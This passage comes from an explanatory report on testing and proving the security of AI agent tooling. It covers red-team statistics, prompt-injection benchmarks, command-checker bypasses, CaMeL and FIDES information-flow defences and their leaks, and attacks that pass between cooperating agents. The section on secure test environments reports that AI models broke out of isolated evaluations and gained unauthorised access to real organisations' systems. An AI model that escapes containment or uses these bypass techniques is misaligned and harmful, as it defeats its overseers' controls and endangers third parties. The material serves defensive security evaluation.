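1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a file from outside "/data/work", and all of them fail. By the 3/N rule, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds may still be as high as 1%. If it is, an attacker who makes another 300 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Even if p is 0.1%, the attacker has a 26% chance.

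The red team therefore has to make many more attempts than the attacker it stands in for. To be 95% confident that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the red team must make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker and fail every time. For an attacker with 300 attempts, that is about 17,500 failures. An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the agent reading each inbox has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the chance that at least one obeys is 63%.

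Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts in system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives these rates for a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
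| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Among other companies' models, the strongest reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 5.5 performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

These low figures come from a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from its public competitions because they worked on several models. The figures depend on what the collection contains. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The newer system card gives 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the results.

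### Why attempts are not independent

The formula for independent attempts can be badly wrong. Four published tests allow a comparison. CAISI repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that model after up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface after 200 attempts. In Anthropic's test, an automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5.

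| Target | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The formula predicts too much success every time because p differs between scenarios. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed in half the scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. But the attacker breaks nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the correct figure is about 50%. The scenarios still unbroken after many attempts tend to be the hard ones, so further attempts on them are less likely to succeed than the average attempt.

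The same data can therefore look reassuring or alarming, depending on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it broke 27 of the 40 scenarios at least once. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one success.

Learning from earlier failures, by contrast, makes the attacker succeed more often. In contests that Jain and colleagues ran, the attacker's success rate in the first round was 0% to 1%, depending on the defending model. After 15 rounds, it was 7.9% to 16.8% and still rising. Their ICML conference abstract gives slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.

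That rise alone is not evidence of learning. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is close to the higher of the two rates. A separate experiment provides better evidence of learning. Attackers had 15 attempts in each of 36 contests. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13, and those that could not won none. In two of the 13, the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, so the fair comparison may be 11 to none. The sample is small and covers only three scenarios, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

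In another comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when each attempt opened a new session, but 17 of 54 when the defender could see the earlier attempts. A red team that stays in one session may therefore understate the success of an attacker who opens a new session for each attempt.

A model's response to the same attack also varies from run to run, unlike the file tool's response to a fixed request on a fixed disk. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 sequences of attacks against the models those sequences had originally defeated, and only 67% of the replays worked. A tester who tries each attack once will record some working attacks as failures.

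### Extrapolating to rare failures

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to produce. Researchers have tried to predict such failures by measuring how close ordinary queries come to causing them. A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Testers can estimate these probabilities even when most are tiny.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the basic calculation. Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose risk is no higher than some threshold τ. If n new queries come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a risk above τ is

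1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, 10,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one that does.

The test set may contain no query above the threshold. In that case, testers can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict floods, to fit a curve to the highest risks seen and extend it. Suppose that of 1,000 test queries, 100 have a risk above one in a million, ten above one in 100,000, and one above one in 10,000. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a risk above one in a thousand, and a service that receives a million queries a day will get about 100 of them.

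*Estimating Tail Risks* tested such forecasts on 7,725 queries (309 questions with 25 paraphrases each). It used estimates from 30% of the queries to model the risk in the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, because both groups come from the same small collection of questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which also predicts how risks grow with the scale of use, similarly assumes that past queries represent future ones. It suggests checking the forecasts against real use and updating them.

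An adaptive attacker violates this assumption, just as an attacker who knows about the prefix check makes the file tool's ordinary failure rate irrelevant. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* defends forecasting on the grounds that a search for bad behaviour can find examples too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss behaviour by searching in the wrong place. The risk of missing behaviour applies to any red team. The rarity of the examples is a reason to prefer forecasts for accidents but not for attacks, since an attacker can deliberately send a query that no ordinary user would.

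Extrapolation is even less useful for the file tool's own code. If the disk doesn't change, a given request either escapes the directory every time or never does. If a thousand requests all stay inside, each has a measured risk of zero, so there is no trend from which to predict whether another request would escape.

### What a null result supports

After a red team finds nothing, the maker can say that this attacker, with this access and this many attempts, did not break this version of the system. How little that may say about a better attacker is clear from Anthropic's coding tests. Gray Swan built a stronger version of its automated attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both versions against the same models on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each:

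| Target | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts, 40 scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 0.15% of attempts, 4 scenarios | 40.30% of attempts, 40 scenarios |

In the earlier result, only about a dozen of 8,000 attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded. These figures exclude Anthropic's probes, an extra safeguard that inspects material from tools before the model acts on it. With the probes, the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios.

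Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it would face, while a real attacker rarely knows the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. This objection is reasonable for a private company's agent, but weaker for a published file tool and a widely available model, which an attacker can combine and attack at home. The test with the earlier attacker may even have been too easy on the models, because Gray Swan trained that attacker against older versions of Claude and then ran it unchanged.

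A null result may also hold for only one type of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 200 attempts in a graphical interface broke it 78.6% of the time. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved browser-based prompt injection, based on a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In a later test with 110 browser environments, Anthropic again measured zero with its strongest safeguards and 2.09% without safeguards, but the same model failed in every coding scenario against the stronger attacker.

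Even the browser result needs qualifying, because the later test used attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and attacks often fail to carry over. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 12% worked against a different model, compared with 67% against the original. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks on more robust models often work on less robust ones, but not the reverse. If newer models are generally more robust, attacks developed against older ones will understate what an attacker could achieve by starting with the new model.

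The report has to identify the tested system as precisely as the attacker. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against this combination, and every success came from an answer by Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. But those requests had passed a filter for cyberattacks, which may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so this result doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks without the filter.

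### Planted flaws

A maker can test a red team by planting flaws for it to find. For the file tool, the maker could secretly restore the old prefix comparison in one copy, let a link error lead to the weaker check in another, and remove the check from the search function in a third. The share of these flaws that the team finds is an estimate of d, the probability that it would find a real one.

Suppose the maker plants ten flaws, one per copy, and the team finds them all. Then d is at least 74% with 95% confidence, because a team with a lower rate would find all ten less than one time in twenty. If the team then finds nothing in the real tool, a 50% suspicion of a flaw falls to about 21% or less, by the formula the previous section applied to code reviews, (1 − d)/(2 − d). If the team finds only two of the ten planted flaws, d is around 20%, and finding nothing in the real tool lowers the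 suspicion only to about 44%.

These figures are valid only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. Programmers tend to plant flaws they understand, so the measured d may be too high for flaws that nobody has thought of. Old flaws from real products are more realistic, but a model may have memorized them during training. The team must also have no other way to spot the changes. If the tool is public, an agent could find every planted flaw by comparing the altered copy with the published version.

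When the target is a model, testers can check the attacker by running it against a weaker model. Jain and colleagues ran a basic attacker against gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 50 times in each scenario. It won more than 70% of the runs in seven scenarios, but none in three others. If an attacker cannot beat a weak model, its failure against a strong one is little evidence that the strong one can resist attack, because the task may be too hard for the attacker or the judge may be unable to recognise a success.

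### Several attackers, and stronger ones

Different attackers find different flaws. Jain and colleagues tested three attackers against each defending model. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. But they made three times as many attempts, so one attacker given more attempts would probably have achieved some of the gain.

One scenario shows that using different attackers can matter more than making more attempts. The defender decided whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker could write the reply to the reviewers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the defender and 20 contests per attacker, GPT-5.4 never succeeded, Opus 4.6 succeeded 11 times, and Gemini itself succeeded 15 times. A maker who had tested with only GPT-5.4 would have reported no successful attacks, even though the defender lost most of its contests against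 each of the other two.

Separate teams should therefore use different models and methods and, at least at first, work without seeing one another's results. Capture-recapture methods can also use the overlap between teams' findings to estimate how much they all missed, with the same weaknesses as for code reviews. Human testers are still worth including. In the competition that CAISI describes, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each.

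### Unwilling attackers and escaping ones

An attacking model may fail because it refuses to attack. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Jain and colleagues list their attackers' refusals among the limits of the benchmark. A criminal could use a model without that training, or undo it in a model with public weights. A red team should report how often its attackers refused and leave those attempts out of the total. If none of 300 attempts succeeds but 250 were refusals, only 50 count, and the bound on p is about 6% instead of 1%.

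Cost limits how much testing most makers can do. One set of Anthropic's coding tests takes 8,000 attempts for each configuration of a model. Nasr and colleagues mention a gradient method that sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, 256,000 in total, to improve a string of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). Makers of small tools can save money by attacking their own code directly, which needs no model on the defending side and produces the same result every time.

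Testing with a capable attacker also requires a secure environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A red team of agents that is given a file tool and told to escape may likewise escape further than intended. Tighter isolation reduces that danger, but it can also remove the network connections and other programs that a real attacker would use.

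### When defenders train against the red team

The better a red team is, the more a developer will want to train against it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI uses the attacker to find weaknesses in its models and make them more robust before release. One reason it gives is that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer measure progress.

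Training a model against a red team's attacks is a sensible way to improve it, but it makes the same red team less useful for evaluating the model. A model that has learned to resist one attacker may have learned only that attacker's habits. Nasr and colleagues found that, among the defences they tested, those that relied on training against known attacks failed against new ones. They also warn developers not to treat the paper's own automated attacks as a target.

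A smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues shows that a repair can stop attacks in one scenario without reducing them in another. They added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 13 in 45 contests to none in the scenario with the scientific paper, but stayed at 18 in 45 in a scenario where the defender had to protect another user's password. A maker who had tested only the first scenario would have wrongly concluded that the repair had solved the problem.

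The remedy is to keep some attackers out of development, as testers do with held-out data. The maker can use one red team as often as it likes during development, then commission another that had no part in it. Once the maker has fixed the flaws the second team found, that team's attacks become regression tests, and the next independent result must come from a different team.

When a red team exposes a flaw in ordinary code, the maker may be able to prevent other attacks as well as the one that exposed it. For example, if a red team reads a file through a link, training the model to avoid suspicious links does not fix the tool. Changing how the tool opens files can prevent all attacks of this kind, whatever input the model gives it.

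## Which security claims about agent tooling can be tested or proved?

Some safeguards in agent tooling, such as path checks, command allowlists, policy engines and sandboxes, are deterministic code. They handle the same request the same way whenever the machine is in the same state, and developers can specify what they should do. Other safeguards, such as refusing instructions hidden in a document or deciding whether an action looks risky, depend on a language model's judgement. Developers can test both kinds, but so far they can prove useful security claims only about the deterministic code.

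### Sorting the makers' claims

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a permission layer for agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to its tools and checks them against the customer's rules. According to the documentation, the product "evaluates each request against defined policies" before allowing access to a tool, where "each request" means each one that passes through the gateway. This is a claim about deterministic code, so AWS could test it on many requests or try to prove it for all of them.

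On its security blog, AWS adds that the gateway "blocks everything by default" once a customer attaches a policy engine. This behavior is also deterministic, but it applies only to traffic routed through the gateway. The gateway would not stop an agent from reaching the same files through a command tool on its own machine. The claim also doesn't hold in AWS's log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them.

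A third claim is different because part of it depends on a model. Customers can write their rules in plain English, and the service uses a model that "interprets what the user intends" and drafts formal policies. The service then checks the drafts against a description of the tools and uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive or too strict. These checks can reject a malformed policy, but they cannot establish that a well-formed one matches what the customer meant.

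### What a permission policy can guarantee

AWS's policies are in Cedar, the access-policy language that Amazon tests against a model in Lean. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a schema fixes the types of users, actions and resources that a policy may mention. The policy itself is a set of permit and forbid rules, which may have conditions attached. Cedar allows a request r exactly when

at least one permit rule matches r, and no forbid rule matches r.

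Cedar's designers made the language simple enough for software to reason about every possible request at once. For the file tool, a permit rule might require the path to match "/data/work/\*", where the asterisk stands for any characters. The slash after "work" excludes "/data/work-private". If this is the only permit rule, it is easy to prove that no path with a different beginning gets permission, whatever the attacker's budget.

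But the pattern also matches "/data/work/../../etc/passwd" and any link inside the directory that leads out of it. Like the containment theorem, the policy concerns only the text of a path, so other code has to give Cedar the file's real location and make sure the tool then opens that same file.

Writing the policy is another source of error. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate an 88-rule English policy for a medical-records agent into the policy language Cedar. Deterministic tools rejected drafts with syntax errors, unknown terms or contradictions. They used a second model to assess whether the drafts matched the English. The researchers, who work for the security company Sondera, say an attacker cannot "convince" the resulting security layer to ignore its rules. That is true of the engine that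 enforces the rules, but it does not show that the rules are right.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through the Cedar policy. Among sessions in which the agent tried to change a record, the policy blocked all 99 adversarial ones, but also 253 of the 259 ordinary ones. Many of those 253 may have broken the written policy, which requires confirmation before each change. But the study did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, and an engine that refused every change would have scored slightly better. Mondl and colleagues also point out that Cedar is stateless. It judges each request by itself, so a rule about the order of actions works only if other code supplies the history.

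### One command, two readings

Mismatches between what a check approves and what then runs are common in coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's machine. A checker breaks the command line into parts and compares them with a list of allowed commands. If it approves the command, it passes the original text to the shell, the program that executes commands, and the shell interprets the text afresh. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public advisories about bypasses of such checks between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them in the open-source agent OpenClaw.

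Li ran the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents on thousands of command lines, then ran the same lines in a real shell inside an isolated container. A checker failed if it approved a line whose actual effects broke the policy. This is differential testing with a strong oracle, because the container run shows which programs started and which files changed.

In some failures, the checker and the shell parsed the end of a command differently. A fault in a shared parsing library caused the checkers of Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI to miss a second command, so they never compared it with their lists of forbidden commands.

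In other cases, the checker parsed the command correctly but knew too little about what it does, so better parsing would not help. Many programs that people use only to inspect files have options that write a file or start another program. Checkers approved between 9 and 47 of 55 test cases of this kind, depending on the product.

In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a matching allow rule also switched off the read-only sandbox. The sandbox by itself prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. With the allow rules in place, Codex approved 39 of the 55 and ran them unconfined.

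Li's remedy, ShellPlan, interprets the command line once. It turns a restricted set of commands into a structured plan, checks the plan, and starts each approved program directly. Li proves that no part of the command text ever reaches a shell. A second theorem limits which files the programs can write, on the assumption that each of them behaves as its specification describes. An experiment with ten models compared ShellPlan with a language model acting as judge:

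| Check before each command | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 100 | Median delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | none |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

The judge's rate of 6 in 90 was measured on these attacks and may be much higher for an attacker who studies the judge. ShellPlan's theorems apply to every command line, so tests are useful mainly for checking their assumptions. Agents complete fewer tasks with ShellPlan, but the losses were concentrated among the smaller models, and all six leading models finished every standard development task. The theorems also leave out the file tool's main risk, because Li excludes attacks that only read files outside the workspace. A leak of "/etc/passwd" would therefore not violate them.

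### Why good judgement has no specification

A proof that a model never obeys an attacker's instructions would need to define which instructions those are, which is difficult. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses a test in which a user asks an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. Both versions are plausible payment instructions. The replacement is an attack because of who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the text may not reveal either.

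A maker can specify a narrower rule, such as that the agent may pay only accounts on an approved list, but ordinary code can enforce that rule without relying on the model. Nobody has managed to state precisely what the model should do in the cases left to its judgement.

A second difficulty is that the same document may lead to a forbidden action on one run and not on the next. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random using those probabilities. Always picking the most probable token removes most of this variation, but some can remain because hosted services process many requests together, and the grouping can change how the arithmetic rounds.

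Removing all randomness from the model would make failures easier to reproduce, but it would not make the model's safety provable. A repeatable model could consistently refuse one planted instruction but obey a rewording of it. An adaptive attacker needs only to find such a rewording, and without a specification no proof could show that none exists.

A maker can therefore report only a success rate for a stated attacker, as in red-teaming, and even a perfect score leaves the true rate uncertain. One test by Garby and colleagues used 47 pairings of a task with an attack and ran each three times, for a total of 141 attacked runs. They calculate that resisting all 141 is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%, because repeating a pairing adds little new information. This range applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

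### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Since nobody can prove that a model will ignore a hidden instruction, some designers instead limit what can happen when it obeys one. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

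1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which cannot use any tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
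4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the records of the values involved and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the chat can fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value, not add a step to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may determine which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot create a new one. The guarantee holds however persuasive the attacker is, because the attacker's text never reaches the planning model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires designers to give the quarantined model no control over the plan.

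The attacker can still corrupt the data. A planted message might say that Bob has a new address, and the unchanged program would send the message meant for Bob to the attacker. The policy in step 5 is meant to prevent this, and could refuse any recipient address that came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same channel, so the policy would refuse the legitimate request too.

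CaMeL can prevent a planted document from adding "read /etc/passwd" to a plan that never involved reading another file. But if the user asks the agent to open whichever file the document names, the attacker chooses the path, and the file tool's own check has to block paths outside the allowed directory.

CaMeL's security also depends on the plan its privileged model writes. One of the benchmark tasks that Garby and colleagues used tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with the policies switched off, the model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker could therefore choose a tool without adding a branch.

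### Labels on every value

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which relies on the same separation but lets the agent choose one action at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. FIDES controls what information the agent's model receives for each choice.

Every piece of data carries two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

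When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model summarise it. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The user can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in a message's body but not in the recipient's address.

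Some tasks depend on what the untrusted text contains, such as creating a meeting if an email asks for one. For these, the design lets the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and the agent's model may see the answer. A single bit is too small to carry an instruction, but an attacker can still choose whether the answer is yes or no.

Costa and colleagues prove that secret data cannot flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Their proof treats the model as a deterministic function and does not cover indirect leaks. For example, if the agent emails a colleague only when a secret figure is high, anyone who notices the email learns something about the figure. They considered a guarantee against such leaks too restrictive, since it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent read something secret.

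### The cost in finished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded once the policies applied. The agents also completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Share of tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
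|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of these losses are intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies exist to prevent. Other losses came from the model's difficulty using variables, and a better model reduced them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

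The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because the researchers used the benchmark's attacks to label the data. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of those attacks used it. An operator has no list of future attacks. If the operator marks a field as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write to it, the policies will let the attack through.

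Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". When Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on, it succeeded in only 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, about half as many as with the policies off. Banking is a hard case because so many of its tasks involve following instructions in files. But the rerun also shows that it would be misleading to quote a system's security with its policies on beside its task performance with them off.

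In AgentDojo's banking set, 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack need a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would not normally include. Fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to defeat those, so only the other 47 test whether the policies work.

Checking a plan before it starts can avoid some wasted effort, because CaMeL may otherwise run for a long time before a policy refuses the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible path, to find any that break a rule. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject a safe plan.

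### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python make strong guarantees difficult. Garby and colleagues found two leaks. One is a version of a puzzle from the 1970s. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and a program starts with two public variables, A and B, both true:

1. If the balance is high, set A to false.
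2. If A is still true, set B to false.
3. If B is still true, send an email.

The program sends the email exactly when the balance is high. If it had tested the balance and sent the email in a single step, CaMeL would have blocked it. But CaMeL restricts a variable only when the program changes it. When the balance is high, step 2 does nothing, so B remains public and the email goes out.

The other leak is outside the interpreter, in code that does no tracking. If a policy stops a program, this code lets the model try again. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker would have trouble exploiting either leak, because the privileged model that writes the programs reads only trusted text. But because of these leaks, CaMeL does not protect secrets in every program it could run.

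Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such mistakes. They proved in Lean that its interpreter has a form of noninterference, the secrecy property that two-run tests check. The theorem allows for a model that answers at random, and it covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. It does not rule out a program leaking secrets through whether it finishes. The protection also depends on people labeling the data correctly and putting checks in front of the sensitive tools.

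LLMbda also lets a program deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, which the researchers call endorsement. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policies turned off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both were on the task with the replaced payment file. Without endorsement, the attack on that task fails, but the agent also can't carry out the user's legitimate request to pay what the file says.

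### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee concerns a single agent, and it can fail when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The planted text did not affect the coordinating agent's own plan, but that agent pasted the summary containing it into a request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the coordinator's requests as trusted user instructions, so its privileged model read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

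All three agents had followed their own plans. The error occurred in the handover, when one agent's untrusted data became another's trusted request. Similarly, a coding agent's checker and shell can each work as designed but interpret a command differently. The researchers' fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instructions.

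On a benchmark of fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with the repair. Researchers who understood the unrepaired system's design could make it send private data to an attacker, even though it would have seemed almost perfectly secure from the benchmark alone.

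## What evidence should a security claim about agent tooling have to meet?

After testing, fuzzing and red-teaming a file tool, its maker still has to decide what to promise about its security, and a buyer has to decide whether the evidence supports that promise. People who evaluate smartcards, ciphers and image classifiers have faced the same problem for years, and makers of agent tooling can learn from them.

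### Scoring the difficulty of an attack

Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating security products, evaluators look for ways to break a product and score each one by its difficulty. The score is the sum of points for five factors:

| Factor | Points | What a capable model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for a day or less, up to 19 for more than six months | Many copies can search at once |
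| Expertise | 0 for a layman, up to 8 for experts in several fields | The model supplies much of it |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, up to 11 for closely guarded details | Little, if the details stay secret |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, up to 10 for a month or more of access | Little, if the attacker needs the victim's own machine |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment, up to 9 for several specially made kinds | Access to the model may itself count as equipment |

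A total below 10 is "Basic", 10 to 13 is "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 is "Moderate", 20 to 24 is "High", and above 24 is "Beyond High". A single working attack that scores below 20 refutes a maker's claim that a product resists attackers of Moderate ability. Evaluators also record the flaws that only a stronger attacker could exploit.

Three of the five factors add nothing to the score of an attack on a published file tool, because the code is public, the attacker can install a private copy, and an ordinary computer is enough. The points must all come from time and expertise, which are the factors a capable model reduces most. A flaw that an expert would need five months to find and exploit scores 15 for time and 6 for expertise, for a total of 21, which is rated High. If a model does the same work within a day for somebody with no experience, the score is 0. A model that its developer offers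 only to selected customers might count as specially made equipment, worth 7 points, but 7 is still Basic. The unchanged tool would go from meeting all but the strictest of the standard's five levels to failing all of them. The flaw that Otto found in WPIDE within six hours would probably have scored 0 on every factor.

The scoring method can accommodate this change. According to Common Criteria, expertise or equipment can substitute for time, and free attack tools can reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The point values are "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may adjust them for a particular technology. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, is a precedent for a separate rating method. But a table for AI-assisted attacks would go out of date with every new model. Publishing the five scores separately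 would be a simpler improvement. An attack that needs closely guarded design details (11 points) and a month of access to the victim's machine (10 points) also totals 21, but a better model would help the attacker much less.

### When the cost of an attack is calculable

For some defences, anyone can calculate how long an attack would take. In one Common Criteria example, users of a terminal choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. That leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding a four-digit number takes about 42 hours on average. An attacker might find it sooner by first trying the numbers people prefer, but cannot exceed 60 guesses an hour.

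Cryptographers make similar calculations with much larger numbers. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so at a trillion guesses a second an attacker would need more than a billion billion years on average. This assumes that nobody has a faster method than trying keys. Cryptographers cannot prove this assumption for the ciphers in common use, so they publish their designs and invite everyone to attack them. Years of failed public attacks are good but not conclusive evidence. SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had been under public scrutiny for about five years when, in 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

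No calculation gives the effort needed to find a logic flaw in a file tool, because that effort depends on how soon somebody notices the flaw. The makers of agent tooling can still state, in definite units, how much effort the best known attack takes, and let outsiders try to find one that takes less.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers who study adversarial examples have learned to distrust easy tests. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a model misread it, such as a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as a truck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that anyone proposing a defence first state what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. They should then attack the defence with methods designed for it, assuming the attacker knows how it works.

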